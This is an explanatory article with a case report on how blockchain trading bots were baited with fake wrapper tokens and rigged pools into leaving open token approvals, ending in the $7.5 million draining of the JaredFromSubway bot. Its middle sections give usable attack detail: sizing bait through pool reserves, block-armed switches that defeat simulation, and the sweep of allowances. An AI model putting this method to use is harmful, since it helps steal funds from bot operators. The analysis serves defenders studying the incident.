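# How automated trading agents on blockchains are tricked into approving malicious contracts

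## How trading bots find trades and give permission to spend

Automated trading agents on blockchains are programs that buy and sell digital tokens without a person approving each trade. They watch a public ledger for price differences and pending orders, and sign a trade whenever they calculate that it will make a profit. Anyone who can make a trade look profitable can therefore influence what these programs sign, including permission for others to spend their money. In June 2026, attackers used such permissions to drain a bot called JaredFromSubway.

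A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, adding entries in batches called blocks. Ethereum, the setting for most of what follows, stores programs as well as balances on its ledger, as do the cheaper networks that copy its design, such as Base, Optimism and Polygon. These programs are called smart contracts, or simply contracts. Each has its own address, can hold money, and runs when somebody sends it a transaction. A token is a contract that contains little more than a table of who owns how much and the functions that change the table.

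A trading bot usually has two parts. In *A Large Scale Study of the Ethereum Arbitrage Ecosystem*, McLaughlin, Kruegel and Vigna (2023) describe an off-chain program that does the financial analysis and a fairly simple on-chain contract that carries out the trades. The program's operator is called a searcher. The contract often holds the working capital, which makes it worth attacking. In *Insecurity Through Obscurity*, Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2025) counted 6,554 bot contracts on Ethereum whose owners had not published the source code.

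### Pools, arbitrage and sandwich trades

Most of these bots trade against pools. A pool is a contract that holds two tokens and sets their price by a formula on its reserves, so a trader needs no human counterparty. In the commonest design the product of the two reserves stays constant: if the pool holds *x* of one token and *y* of the other, then *xy* = *k* before and after every trade. A trader who pays in an amount Δx receives

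Δy = y·Δx / (x + Δx),

which is the form given in Ethereum's *Uniswap and Constant Product Market Makers (CPMM)*, leaving out the small fee that a real pool keeps.

Suppose a pool holds 100 WETH (ether, Ethereum's own currency, in token form) and 200,000 USDC (a token worth one dollar). The price is 2,000 USDC per WETH. A trader pays 10,000 USDC and receives 100 × 10,000 / 210,000, or 4.76 WETH, at an average price of 2,100. The pool now holds 210,000 USDC and 95.24 WETH, and its price has risen to 2,205. A bigger order or a smaller pool would have moved the price further.

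That makes arbitrage possible. If a second pool with the original reserves still sells WETH at 2,000 USDC, a bot can spend 5,000 USDC there, get 2.44 WETH, and sell it to the first pool for 5,244 USDC, a profit of 244 USDC before fees. The prices in the two pools end up nearly equal, at about 2,100 USDC. Economists generally consider this useful because it keeps prices consistent across markets.

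A sandwich trade takes its profit from the trader instead. The bot sees the 10,000 USDC order before it executes and first buys 4.76 WETH for 10,000 USDC of its own, which pushes up the price. The trader's order then gets 4.33 WETH rather than 4.76. Finally, the bot sells its 4.76 WETH for 10,950 USDC, a gain of 950. Real orders normally set a minimum amount the trader will accept, which limits how far the bot can push the price.

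Both trades depend on a transaction's position relative to others. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. Bots also earn MEV through liquidation, in which they repay part of an under-secured loan and receive the borrower's collateral at a discount.

### From a pending order to a settled trade

In the sandwich example, the trader's wallet broadcasts the order, which joins the mempool, a public queue of pending transactions. Every searcher connected to the network can read the order there.

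The searcher's program uses the pool's reserves and formula to calculate how the order will move the price and how much to buy ahead of it. It runs similar calculations for a great many pools. Anyone can create a pool by having an exchange's factory contract deploy one for a chosen pair of tokens. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 733,257 two-token pool creations on Ethereum up to the end of June 2026. Strangers made most of the pools a bot might use, for tokens its operator has probably never heard of.

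The bot then simulates the trade by running the planned transactions on a copy of the chain's current state. If the simulation ends with more money than it began with, after fees, the trade is a candidate. The simulation covers only the copied state and those transactions, so it doesn't show what a contract might do an hour later.

The searcher then packs three transactions into a bundle (its own purchase, the trader's order, and its own sale) and sends it to a block builder, which assembles blocks and accepts payment for placing transactions in a given order. Builders bid for the next block, and the proposer, the participant whose turn it is to add that block, takes the highest bid. On Ethereum, a new turn begins every 12 seconds. Bundling services also run their own simulations and, according to *There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Torres, 2026), forward a bundle only if all its transactions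 succeed.

At settlement, the bot's contract pays out its own tokens and collects the proceeds. A transaction is atomic, meaning it takes effect as a whole or not at all. An arbitrage contract can therefore check its balance at the end and cancel the whole transaction if it has lost money, so a bad trade costs at most the transaction fee. Operators rely heavily on this protection, which works well against last-moment price changes.

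The public queue matters less than it used to. Heimbach and colleagues found that the share of Ethereum swaps visible there before execution fell from 60% in mid-2023 to below 20% by mid-2026, as users moved to private channels that send orders directly to builders. Some of those channels still show orders to approved searchers, who bid for the right to trade just after them. Searchers can also find arbitrage between pools from the latest block, without a pending order. Base and Optimism have no public queue, so many searchers there send speculative transactions that check for a profitable trade as they execute, rather than calculating one in advance, and most of these transactions find none.

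### Pushing tokens and letting others pull them

A bot has to hand over one token to receive another. *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015), the standard interface for tokens on Ethereum, defines two ways to do this. The owner can call `transfer`, which immediately moves a stated amount to another address. Or the owner can call `approve`, which names another address, the spender, and an amount. This moves no tokens, but the token contract records an allowance. The spender can later call `transferFrom` one or more times to take tokens from the owner's balance until the allowance runs out, without another signature from the owner. The `allowance` function returns how much the spender may still take.

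For most of its trades, a bot needs only the first method, pushing tokens to the pool, and not the second, letting a contract pull them. This is how payment works on the second version of Uniswap, an exchange whose design many others copied. Uniswap's *Swaps* explains that a pool compares its current token balances with the balances it last recorded, and treats the difference as the trader's payment. The trader must therefore send the tokens before calling the pool's `swap` function. If these steps were separate transactions, somebody else could claim the tokens in between, so a contract does both in one transaction. People who trade by hand use a shared router contract for this, while a bot uses its own contract.

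McLaughlin and colleagues describe a trade from February 2021 in which a bot's contract sent 139 WETH directly to a pool on the exchange SushiSwap and received 5.7 WBTC, a token that tracks bitcoin. The contract exchanged the WBTC for 2.2 million Tether, a token that tracks the dollar, on another exchange, 0x, where somebody had placed a very large order at a price far above the market. It then sent the Tether directly to a Uniswap pool and received 1,352 WETH. The operator made about $2 million in a single transaction, and neither pool needed an approval to take its payment.

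Other contracts have to pull the tokens from the caller. A wrapper contract, for example, takes a deposit of one token and issues another, called a wrapper token, that the holder can redeem for the deposit. One widely used wrapper token is wstETH, which represents a deposit of stETH, the token that the staking service Lido gives to people who lock up ether through it. According to Lido's documentation, the caller must approve the wrapper contract for at least the amount to be wrapped before calling `wrap`. The contract then collects the stETH and issues wstETH in return. Ethereum's standard for vaults, which are contracts that take deposits of a token and issue shares in the pool, likewise requires every vault to accept deposits by `approve` and `transferFrom`.

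To take a profitable route through a wrapper, a bot's contract has to call `approve` and name the wrapper as spender, because sending tokens directly is not enough. A program that builds its routes automatically will have a general rule for this step that takes the address to approve from the route.

An approval can outlast the trade, because the ERC-20 `approve` function takes a spender and an amount but no expiry date. If the bot approves 10 WETH and the wrapper pulls 10, the allowance returns to zero. If the wrapper pulls only 4, a residual allowance of 6 remains, and the wrapper can use it at any later time on whatever WETH the bot then holds. If it pulls nothing, all 10 remain. The owner can cancel the permission by approving the same spender for zero, which takes another call to the token contract. *ERC-7674* (Shape, Melnik and Croubois, 2024) proposed a form of approval that lapses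 at the end of the transaction, on the grounds that users commonly leave approvals behind unintentionally.

Cancelling failed trades does not prevent this. A failed transaction undoes all its changes, including any approval, but approvals made in successful trades remain. A leftover allowance does not lower the bot's balance, so a contract that checks its balance at the end of the trade will not detect it.

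### How much the bots trade, and how fast

The best recent count of arbitrage comes from Base, where Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, found 21.4 million arbitrages completed by 4,365 bot addresses between June 2025 and February 2026. The same addresses sent another 985.6 million transactions that either failed or probed for a profit and made no trade. Over the nine months, the bots averaged more than 40 attempts a second, and about one in 47 completed an arbitrage.

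The individual trades are small. On Polygon, *The Origins of MEV* (2026) counted 360,026 arbitrages over four weeks in March 2026, with a combined value of $334,799, or an average of 93 cents each. Trading between pools and conventional exchanges such as Binance is bigger and more concentrated. *Where Does MEV Really Come From?* (2026) estimates that it made up about half the volume in two large Uniswap pools for ether and dollar tokens in September 2025. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) found that three searchers accounted for 90% of this trading volume on Ethereum in the first quarter of 2025.

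Sandwich trading has shrunk on Ethereum as orders have left the public queue. Heimbach and colleagues identified 1,786,785 sandwiches of publicly visible orders between July 2023 and June 2026, and the daily count fell sharply over that period. They attributed the sandwiches to 195 bots, one of which carried out 55% of them. Nearly 99% of the attacks made a gain in the traded token before fees, and the median profit was around $10.

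Published totals for sandwich profits need more caution than these counts. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, an April 2026 analysis on the forum of Flashbots, the organisation behind an early bundling service, examined figures from EigenPhi, a widely cited dashboard. EigenPhi showed $4.75 million of sandwich profit over 30 days, and three trades made up about 99% of it. In the largest, the bot sold a tiny fraction of an obscure token for 50 cents, which implied a price of about $5 billion per token. The dashboard valued what the bot had left at that price and reported a profit of $2.36 million, although the remainder would have sold for less than a cent. Correcting the three trades cut the average profit from about $76 per sandwich to under $1. That is well below the $10 median in *No Place to Hide*, but the two figures cover different periods, and the lower one is a mean for a single month.

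Some dashboards have probably also missed some of JaredFromSubway's activity. Flashbots noted that detection of sandwiches dropped noticeably when the bot moved to a new version of its contract, which made more use of other people's trades to shift prices. Counts of the bot's trades are more reliable than estimates of the money involved, but neither is exact.

A person can't practically approve these trades one at a time. A searcher on Ethereum has at most 12 seconds before the next block, and rivals are reading the same data. On Base and Optimism, a block comes every two seconds. McLaughlin and colleagues found that arbitrage opportunities between 2020 and 2022 typically lasted one to three blocks, well under a minute. Even if they lasted longer, a 93-cent trade wouldn't cover a reviewer's pay. The bots on Base completed about 78,000 arbitrages a day. At ten seconds each, one person would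 need nine days of nonstop work to review one day's trades.

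## The argument from design: why a profit signal can be manufactured

Nobody reviews a bot's trades one by one, so the bot needs a fixed rule for which ones to sign. The rule is much the same for arbitrage, sandwich trades and liquidations. The bot reads the current state of the chain, computes the trade that would earn the most, simulates it, and signs if the gain exceeds the costs. Strangers can write part of the state that the bot reads, so they can influence what it signs without stealing a key or breaking into anything. This follows from how the bots are designed and doesn't depend on evidence of past thefts.

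### The decision rule

Many operators keep their code secret, so researchers have to infer how a bot makes decisions by studying the transactions it sends. Pahari and colleagues did this to find out which bots calculate their trades in advance. They reasoned that an operator can write a route into a contract ahead of time, because a route is only a list of pools and tokens, but the amounts depend on the pools' reserves at the time of the trade. If the traded amount appears in the data sent with a transaction, the bot's off-chain program has almost certainly calculated it beforehand.

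Some bots do both, most commonly by having the program send a minimum amount and the contract recalculate the best input as the trade executes. The contract uses the larger amount if the best input has risen and abandons the trade if it has fallen.

In symbols, let *R* stand for the reserves of the pools on a route, *x* for the amount the bot puts in, f(x, R) for the amount it gets back, and *c* for transaction fees and any payment to the block builder. The bot finds the input x\* that maximises f(x, R) − x, and signs if

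f(x\*, R) − x\* > c.

This rule does not depend on who created the pools or why the gain exists. Operators can add filters for suspicious tokens, but these only narrow the set of trades the rule applies to.

For constant-product pools, x\* has an exact formula. *An Efficient Algorithm for Optimal Routing Through Constant Function Market Makers* (2023) gives one for a single pool with a fee. *A Formal Approach to AMM Fee Mechanisms with Lean 4* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof that only one input maximises the gain when a trader arbitrages such a pool against an outside price. Two bots with different code should therefore choose the same amount when they see the same reserves and prices.

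This makes a bot predictable even if its code is unreadable. Yang and colleagues found that six of the ten bots that sent the most bundles had obfuscated contract code, whose structure is hard to follow. The obfuscation is sometimes deliberate and sometimes a by-product of making the code cheaper to run. Either way, an attacker can work out from the pool how much the bot will put into it.

### What strangers can write

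Yang and colleagues assume in their security analysis that the attacker can send transactions, deploy contracts and call other people's contracts, but can't use anyone else's private keys, tamper with the ledger or control how blocks are built. Anyone who can pay the transaction fees has the same abilities, which are enough to create a token, issue any quantity of it to oneself, open a pool for it and choose the opening price.

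Trading history is also easy to fake. *Why Trick Me* (2023) examines "honeypot" tokens, which people can buy from a pool but can't sell back. The creator trades the token between their own accounts to make it look popular and its price appear to be rising. Some of these tokens work normally until enough people have bought them, then block sales. The study counts MEV bots as well as human traders among the potential victims.

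A sandwich bot chooses its trades based partly on pending orders, which anyone can broadcast. An order that accepts a very poor price looks profitable to sandwich, whether its sender was careless or wrote it as bait.

An outsider needs a lot of money to move the price in a large pool of WETH and USDC, and other traders quickly take the resulting profit. But a newly invented token has no outside market, so a bot can only compare its price with prices in the pools the token's creator set up.

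An attacker can also bait a bot with real profit by creating a price gap, funding it, and letting the bot take the gain. The bot's calculation is then correct, but it doesn't show why somebody is offering the money.

### How the reserves fix the size of an approval

The JaredFromSubway attack began with a trade of this kind. CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis*, by a blockchain security company, gives the reserves and the amounts. The attackers had created fWETH, a token that posed as a wrapper token for WETH, and a second token called fCAP. The bot could obtain one fWETH for each WETH it deposited. The attackers had also set up two pools:

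- The fWETH pool held 0.1 fWETH and 0.1 fCAP.
- The WETH pool held 0.086034434 fCAP and 0.116281375 WETH.

One fCAP therefore cost about 1 fWETH in the fWETH pool and sold for about 1.35 WETH in the WETH pool. To collect the difference, the bot had to wrap WETH into fWETH, exchange the fWETH for fCAP, and sell the fCAP for WETH.

The best input for this route can be calculated from the constant-product rule. CertiK doesn't calculate it, so the formula and arithmetic here are a separate check on its figures. They assume the common pool fee of 0.3%, which reproduces the outputs CertiK recorded. With that fee, a fraction r = 0.997 of each payment counts towards the trade.

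Let a₁ and b₁ be the fWETH and fCAP in the fWETH pool, and let a₂ and b₂ be the fCAP and WETH in the WETH pool. A bot that puts in *x* gets back

f(x) = r²·b₁·b₂·x / [a₁·a₂ + r·(a₂ + r·b₁)·x].

The gain, f(x) − x, grows at first because the price gap is wide. Each additional unit narrows the gap, and eventually another unit returns less than it cost. The gain peaks at

x\* = [r·√(a₁·b₁·a₂·b₂) − a₁·a₂] / [r·(a₂ + r·b₁)].

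With CertiK's reserves, the numerator is 0.00136865 and the denominator is 0.18517723, which gives an x\* of 0.007391034 WETH. The bot approved and wrapped 0.007391033 WETH.

The bot put in roughly $13, at the price CertiK used to value the stolen WETH (about $1,742 per WETH). It got back 0.008567 WETH, for a gain of 0.001176 WETH, or about $2. CertiK reports a net gain of 0.002352 WETH, exactly twice the difference between its own input and output figures, and doesn't explain the doubling.

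The bot's input matched the formula's prediction to six significant figures, which is good evidence that the bot was maximising its profit. Near the peak, the gain barely changes with the input. Putting in 5% less would have reduced the gain by only 0.2%, so a bot using a rough rule could have earned almost as much with a noticeably different amount. This is only one trade, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

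Whoever sets the reserves therefore sets the size of the approval. If the attackers had made all four reserves 1,000 times larger, the numerator would have grown by a factor of a million and the denominator by a factor of 1,000, so the best input would have been 7.39 WETH and the bot would have approved that amount.

Larger bait does require more capital. The attackers could issue as much fWETH and fCAP as they liked, but they had to supply real WETH. The formula implies that x\* can't exceed b₂/4, whatever the other three reserves are, so an attacker who wants a bot to approve 100 WETH in one trade of this form must put at least 400 WETH in the pool. The attacker doesn't spend most of that money, because the bot removes only part of it. In the first bait trade, the WETH pool held about $200 and the bot removed about $15.

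### What a simulation can't show

A simulation runs the transactions on a copy of the chain and tests only whether the bot ends up with more money. It correctly showed a profit for the first bait trade, but it doesn't show whether the bot has also left somebody with permission to spend its money later.

If the wrapper in the same trade issued the fWETH but didn't collect the WETH that the bot had approved, the pools would work as before, so the bot would still receive 0.008567 WETH. The results below are calculated from CertiK's figures.

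| | Wrapper collects the WETH | Wrapper doesn't collect it |
|---|---:|---:|
| WETH the bot pays | 0.007391 | 0 |
| WETH the bot receives | 0.008567 | 0.008567 |
| Change in the bot's balance | +0.001176 | +0.008567 |
| Residual allowance | 0 | 0.007391 |

The dangerous trade looks more profitable than the honest one because the bot's balance is higher by exactly the amount that the wrapper can still take. A contract that checks only whether it has lost money will accept this result, and a bundling service that checks only whether the transactions succeed will forward it. Comparing the actual balance with the expected one would reveal that something was wrong. So would reading the allowance during the transaction, which is one of the on-chain checks that can remedy this.

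Control over the reserves lets an attacker obtain an approval of a chosen size, but it doesn't guarantee a profitable theft. In this example, an attacker who later collects the 0.007391 WETH has already let the bot take 0.008567 from the pool, and so loses 0.001176, the same as in the honest trade. To profit, the attacker needs allowances worth more than the bait paid out to get them. The amount taken from a bot therefore overstates the attacker's profit by the cost of the bait.

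Even a simulation that did check allowances could be wrong, because the chain can change before the trade executes. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *TxT* (2023), which analyses how Ethereum runs contracts, confirms that a transaction may not follow the same path through the code as an identical test run. Somebody else's transaction may have changed a relevant value in the meantime. Contracts can also read values that change between blocks, such as the block number.

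Human traders face the same problem. *WalletProbe* (2025) tested browser-based wallets and found that all ten with a simulation feature were vulnerable to it. These wallets simulated only the user's transaction, so they couldn't account for another transaction running earlier in the same block.

Thieves have already exploited this gap against a person. On a phishing website, a victim's wallet simulated a transaction and showed a tiny gain. The site's operators then changed the contract's state, and the victim signed about 30 seconds later, according to ScamSniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing*. The victim lost 143.45 ETH, or about $460,000, according to SC Media's *Transaction simulation spoofing attack targets cryptocurrency wallets*. A contract may also be able to detect that it's running in a simulation. The wallet company ZenGo found this weakness in several products, though TechTarget's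 *ZenGo finds transaction simulation flaw in Coinbase others* reported that the company had no evidence of attackers using it.

A bot works much faster than a person, but it still signs before the block builder has settled the final order of transactions, and the June attackers exploited this. According to CertiK, the fake wrapper checked a status value in another contract and skipped collecting its payment only if that value matched the current block number. The attackers set the value with a transaction that they paid to have placed ahead of the bot's trade in the same block. A simulation run before that transaction would have shown the wrapper collecting its payment normally.

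Testing the wrapper with a small real trade wouldn't have helped much, because a clean record is weak evidence about a contract whose creator can change how it behaves. The attackers first used the switch 6,003 blocks after the first bait trade, or about 20 hours at 12 seconds a block. Until then, the wrapper collected what it was owed.

### What a more general bot earns, and what it risks

An operator could avoid most of this by trading only tokens and pools that a person has reviewed. Nathan Worsley, who had baited sandwich bots with a token of his own design, said in 2021 that the risk grows as an engineer generalises a bot to capture more opportunities. Each additional kind of token, pool or wrapper the bot accepts exposes it to more code written by strangers.

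Operators accept that risk because being selective costs them money. *Remeasuring the Arbitrage and Sandwich Attacks of Maximal Extractable Value in Ethereum* (2024) found MEV activity involving about 130,000 tokens and more than 81,000 pools on the second version of Uniswap alone. After mid-April 2023, meme tokens, which trade mostly on internet popularity, overtook dollar tokens as the second-largest category. Their prices swing widely and their pools are small, so each order moves the price sharply and leaves more profit for a bot. The study concludes that searchers prioritized emerging tokens because the likely profits were greater.

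A new token in a small pool with a large price gap could be a good opportunity or a trap, and a bot can't tell which from the reserves alone. A bot that rejects everything that looks like a trap will also reject some of its best trades.

The most general bots copy any transaction, whatever its purpose, as long as their own copy makes money. *The MEV Saga* (2023) describes bots that watch the public queue, copy other people's profitable transactions and offer a higher fee to go first. They can alter a copied transaction so that the payment goes to their own address.

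This speed and flexibility sometimes pays off. In July 2023, attackers stole $52 million from the exchange Curve and several related projects. Fortune (2023) reported that an anonymous trader known as c0ffeebabe.eth used an arbitrage bot to get ahead of the attackers and then helped return some of the money, though it said this might have been luck. In September 2026, a bot intercepted $7.7 million of rsETH, a token that represents staked ether. A bot limited to transactions its operator had reviewed in advance would probably have missed both opportunities.

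Such windfalls are rare, and ordinary trades earn very little. The JaredFromSubway bot made about $2 on the first bait trade and, according to CertiK, eventually lost about $7.5 million. Earning that back at $2 a trade would take more than 3.6 million trades. Whether a general bot is still worth running depends on how many good trades it makes for each trap it falls into and how much money a trap can take.

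### How often this happens

We can't work out that ratio from the bots' design. To lose money through a leftover approval, a bot must accept a route through an unfamiliar contract, approve that contract to spend its tokens, and fail to detect that some of the approval remains. The bot must also hold enough money to make the theft worthwhile, and someone must attempt it. It's hard to know how many bots meet even the first few conditions without access to their code.

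The volume of trading suggests that most apparent profits are real, since bots couldn't keep completing millions of arbitrages if a large share of them led to thefts of this size. But even a small share could be very costly. Completed thefts are the most visible evidence, and they establish only a minimum number of attacks, not how many unused traps exist or how many bots would fall for them. The bait trade looks like any other successful arbitrage if the attacker never uses the trap, and there is no trade to find if a bot's filter rejects the bait.

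## Case report: the draining of the JaredFromSubway bot in June 2026

At 18:49 UTC on 20 June 2026, unknown attackers took about $7.5 million in tokens from the JaredFromSubway trading bot in a single transaction. Within the previous hour, the bot itself had given them permission to move the tokens during trades that earned it small profits, so they didn't need a stolen key.

The bot has sandwiched traders on Ethereum since early 2023, according to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026). Gizmodo's *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot ‘Jaredfromsubway’ Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M* (2026) cites an estimate that the bot accounted for roughly 70% of Ethereum's sandwich attacks between November 2024 and October 2025. The drained contract is the operator's second version, active since August 2024, according to Protos'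 *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot*.

That contract held large balances of WETH, USDC and USDT, and it was normal for the bot to commit a lot of money for a tiny profit. The Block reports that in May 2026 the bot used more than $1.14 million in WETH to sandwich a swap worth a few dollars by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Such trades usually carry little risk because a sandwich bot sells what it bought almost immediately.

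The main technical accounts come from security companies and are CertiK's incident analysis, BlockSec's *~$18M Lost* (2026) and Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey* (2026). The pseudonymous developer banteg, who works on the investment platform Yearn, also wrote a forensic report. The Block, Protos and CryptoSlate's *Ethereum’s Jaredfromsubway MEV bot drained after approving its own $7.5M theft* each summarised parts of banteg's report. All these analysts worked from the public ledger because the operator has not made a verified public statement about how the bot works. They agree closely on which tokens moved, but less on why the bot acted as it did. The companies sell security services, so their advice deserves more caution than their figures, which anyone can check against the ledger.

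### The fake market

The attackers' main tool was a set of fake wrapper tokens for WETH, USDC and USDT. BlockSec found that each one copied the real token's full name and added an "f" to its symbol, so a token called "USD Coin" had the symbol fUSDC. Like a genuine wrapper, each had functions for depositing and redeeming the real token. It also had a withdrawal function that only the attackers could call, which took real tokens from the bot, up to the bot's remaining allowance for that wrapper.

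The attackers also gave the bot somewhere to trade the fakes. They deployed their own factory contract and used it to create pools in the style of Uniswap v2, about 44 by BlockSec's count. These pools produced the same log entries as genuine ones, so software that finds trades by reading the logs couldn't distinguish them. According to CertiK, the attackers then made a few trades of their own to push the prices apart, which created an arbitrage opportunity.

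BlockSec places the construction of the market in blocks 25354424 through 25354519. The bot made its first bait trade in block 25354425, about 12 seconds after construction began and nearly 19 minutes before it ended. The trade earned the bot about $2. It was an arbitrage between pools, although the bot is better known for sandwich trades.

The published analyses don't explain how the bot determined which functions to call on a new wrapper. It may have had built-in support for wrappers of this type, in which case the attackers had probably studied its earlier trades. Or it may have copied the calls from one of the attackers' transactions. Other operators would benefit from knowing which it did, because a bot that could do neither would have ignored the route.

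### From an honest wrapper to an open approval

For about 20 hours, the wrappers collected everything the bot approved. According to CertiK, each wrapper had a setting for the address of a coordinating contract and behaved normally while the setting was empty. BlockSec says the earliest wrappers had no such switch, but the effect on the bot was the same.

The attackers then connected the wrappers to the coordinator. After that, a wrapper did not collect its payment in any block the attackers had marked, and the coordinator recorded the unused allowance.

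A mark lasted only one block, so the attackers had to pay block builders for a new marking transaction each time. CertiK counted about a dozen such updates, and BlockSec counted about 13 transactions in which the bot left approvals open. The Block reports that banteg called the mechanism a block-armed switch. His report distinguishes small "unarmed" trades, in which the wrapper took the bot's principal, from large "armed" trades, in which it didn't.

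The attackers hid the trap from tests run at other times by marking single blocks. But CertiK and BlockSec both concluded that the bot never checked whether a wrapper had used its approval. If they are right, a wrapper that never collected anything might have worked just as well, and the attackers may have been guarding against a check that this bot didn't make.

There isn't much evidence for both companies' claim that the early trades were a way of building the bot's trust. The bot traded with a new wrapper within a block of its market appearing, so it didn't require a good track record for small trades. It might have had a spending limit that rose with each success, but the trades would also have grown without one, because the attackers controlled the reserves that determined their size. The early trades may have mainly given the attackers time to test their contracts and see how the bot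 responded.

Blockaid reports that the bot's approvals per wrapper rose from roughly 0.007 WETH to 0.6, then 8.6, then 10.1 and finally about 92.16. In one of the 0.6 WETH trades, the bot put in about 0.602 WETH and got back 0.603, a gain of about $2. In the last bait trade, roughly six blocks before the sweep, it gave six approvals, each for about 92.16 WETH (about $160,000).

Blockaid's report treats all of these as standing approvals, which is wrong for at least the smallest. CertiK found that the wrapper used up the approval in the first bait trade, and The Block reports that Blockaid itself said the small test trades consumed their approvals. The figures therefore show how the trades grew, but not how much unused approval had built up at each stage.

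### Why the attackers could afford large bait

Bait of this size would normally have been expensive, because in a route like the first bait trade, the pool of real WETH must hold at least four times the approval. An approval of 92.16 WETH would need a pool of about 369 WETH, worth around $640,000.

The attackers may not have had that much. Martin, who writes for the token scanner RektRadar, reports in *JaredFromSubway's bot lost $7.5M to fake tokens. We had already flagged them* that the wallet that received the stolen tokens got its first funds, about 19.9 ETH, on 7 June. That would have supported an approval of about 5 WETH in a trade of this form. The attackers used several wallets and could have had more money elsewhere, but they probably didn't need it.

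BlockSec describes a cheaper route, in which the bot wrapped a real token into a fake one, traded it through pools that held only fakes, and redeemed the result for real tokens. The attackers could issue as many fakes as they wanted, so making these pools large cost them only transaction fees. The only real money the bot received came from the redemption, and BlockSec says the amount was small.

The sources don't give the accounting, but it follows from these details. Suppose a trade of 92.16 WETH earned the same percentage as the 0.602 WETH trade. With an honest wrapper, the bot would pay 92.16 WETH and get back 92.33. With an armed wrapper, it would pay nothing and get back 0.17. Either way, its balance would rise by 0.17 WETH, or about $300. The armed wrapper left the bot's principal in place, so the attackers had to fund only the small gains, the transaction fees and the payments to block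 builders.

This also made the trap harder to detect, because a redemption that paid out only the gain would leave no surplus, and the bot's final balance would match the expected one. To detect the problem, the bot would have to check the remaining allowance or the individual transfers.

Nobody has published the attackers' total spending. At the same profit rate of about 0.19%, they would have needed to give the bot roughly $14,000 in gains to get it to approve $7.5 million. The real figure could easily be several times higher or lower, since the rate comes from a single small trade and the bot probably approved some amounts more than once. Payments to builders would be extra. BlockSec reports one, of 0.01 ETH (about $17), to get the final sweep into a block. Even if the whole operation cost ten times the estimate, the attackers would have made about $50 for every dollar they spent.

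### The sweep

The sweep took place in a single transaction in block 25360696. The coordinating contract called the withdrawal function on 66 wrappers, one after another. CryptoSlate, following banteg's report, reports that each wrapper checked the bot's balance and its remaining allowance, then transferred what was available. According to Blockaid, the transaction moved 1,474.58 WETH, 2,870,573 USDC and 2,035,760 USDT.

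BlockSec and Martin report the same amounts. CertiK's figures for the two dollar tokens total about $3,750 less. CertiK doesn't explain the difference, which hardly affects the result.

The bot played no part in this final transaction, so switching it off a minute earlier would not have prevented the loss. The operator would have had to cancel the approvals or move the money.

The approvals were also limited in size. Martin warns operators against unlimited approvals, which many traders grant to save on fees. But according to The Block's summary of banteg's report, there were 16 open allowances of about 92.16 WETH each, which together account for all the WETH taken. Each was for a plausible trading amount, and the loss came from having so many open.

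The attackers probably made so many wrappers because they needed many separate allowances. Under the ERC-20 standard, a new approval for the same spender replaces the previous one instead of adding to it. If the bot had approved 92.16 WETH to one wrapper 16 times, that wrapper could have taken only 92.16 WETH. To take 1,474.58 WETH, the attackers needed 16 different wrappers, each with its own allowance.

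The dollar tokens seem to have followed the same pattern. CryptoSlate lists repeated transfers of about $143,000 in USDC and $149,000 in USDT. At those sizes, about 20 transfers would account for the stolen USDC and about 14 for the USDT. With the 16 for WETH, that makes around 50 transfers, somewhat fewer than the 60 wrappers that CertiK says the bot had approved. One possible reason is that the bot ran out of a token before the last wrappers tried to take it.

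### How the published counts fit together

News reports gave different numbers for the size of the attack, but most of them count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 131 contracts | Fake tokens that the attackers deployed | CertiK |
| 66 contracts | Wrappers that the attackers called in the sweep | CertiK, Blockaid |
| 60 contracts | Wrappers in the sweep that had an approval from the bot | CertiK |
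| About 44 pools | Pools from the attackers' own factory | BlockSec |
| 423 approvals in 42 transactions | Approvals that the bot gave to the attackers' contracts | Blockaid |
| About 13 transactions | Trades that left approvals open | BlockSec |
| 16 allowances of about 92.16 WETH | WETH permissions still open at the sweep | banteg, in The Block |

The figures of 66 and 131 are compatible, and CertiK uses both. Blockaid counts the 66 impostors of real tokens separately from the invented tokens that the attackers paired with them, such as fCAP. The other 65 contracts may include these invented tokens as well as wrappers that the attackers never used, but CertiK doesn't give a breakdown.

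The 423 approvals left at most 60 wrappers with permission to take anything, partly because many came from unarmed trades, in which the wrapper used up the allowance immediately. If Blockaid's 42 transactions include BlockSec's 13, about 29 of the 42 were unarmed. In the armed trades, a later approval to the same wrapper would have replaced an earlier one.

### How long the attack took

The Block, citing Blockaid, reports that the attackers deployed the 66 fake tokens over several weeks, and Gizmodo and CryptoSlate give similar accounts. Blockaid's own written report doesn't mention this timeline, and the block numbers don't support it.

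The first bait trade came 6,271 blocks before the sweep. At 12 seconds a block, that is 20 hours and 54 minutes, or slightly longer if some proposers missed their turns. The other times in the table that have a block number use the same conversion.

| Time before the sweep | Block | Event | Source |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 13 days | | The attackers' wallet receives its first funds | Martin |
| 25 hours | | A scanner rates an fWETH token as a likely fake | Martin |
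| 20 hours 54 minutes | 25354425 | The bot makes its first bait trade | CertiK |
| 54 minutes | 25360428 | The attackers begin marking blocks | CertiK |
| 35 minutes | 25360519 | The bot begins to leave approvals open, by BlockSec's dating | BlockSec |
| About 1 minute | About 25360690 | The bot makes its last and largest bait trade | Blockaid |
| 0 | 25360696 | The attackers sweep the bot's tokens | Blockaid |

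The scanner's record shows that at least one fake token existed about four hours before the first bait trade, and therefore before the date BlockSec gives for the start of construction. The wallet's funding shows that the attackers had begun some preparation by 7 June. They may also have spent weeks studying the bot and writing their contracts, which would leave no trace on the ledger. But the known deployments took place in little more than a day.

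The accounts differ on when the open approvals began to build up. CertiK puts the start 268 blocks before the sweep, and BlockSec puts it 177 blocks before. BlockSec also says this phase lasted about 600 blocks, which can't be right, because it would then have continued for more than an hour after the sweep. Protos, citing banteg's analysis, reports 97 blocks, or about 19 minutes. Protos doesn't give the start and end blocks, so banteg may have counted only the later, larger trades.

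On all of these timelines, the permissions built up within an hour. An operator who checked the bot's open approvals once a day would probably have found nothing wrong at the last check before the theft.

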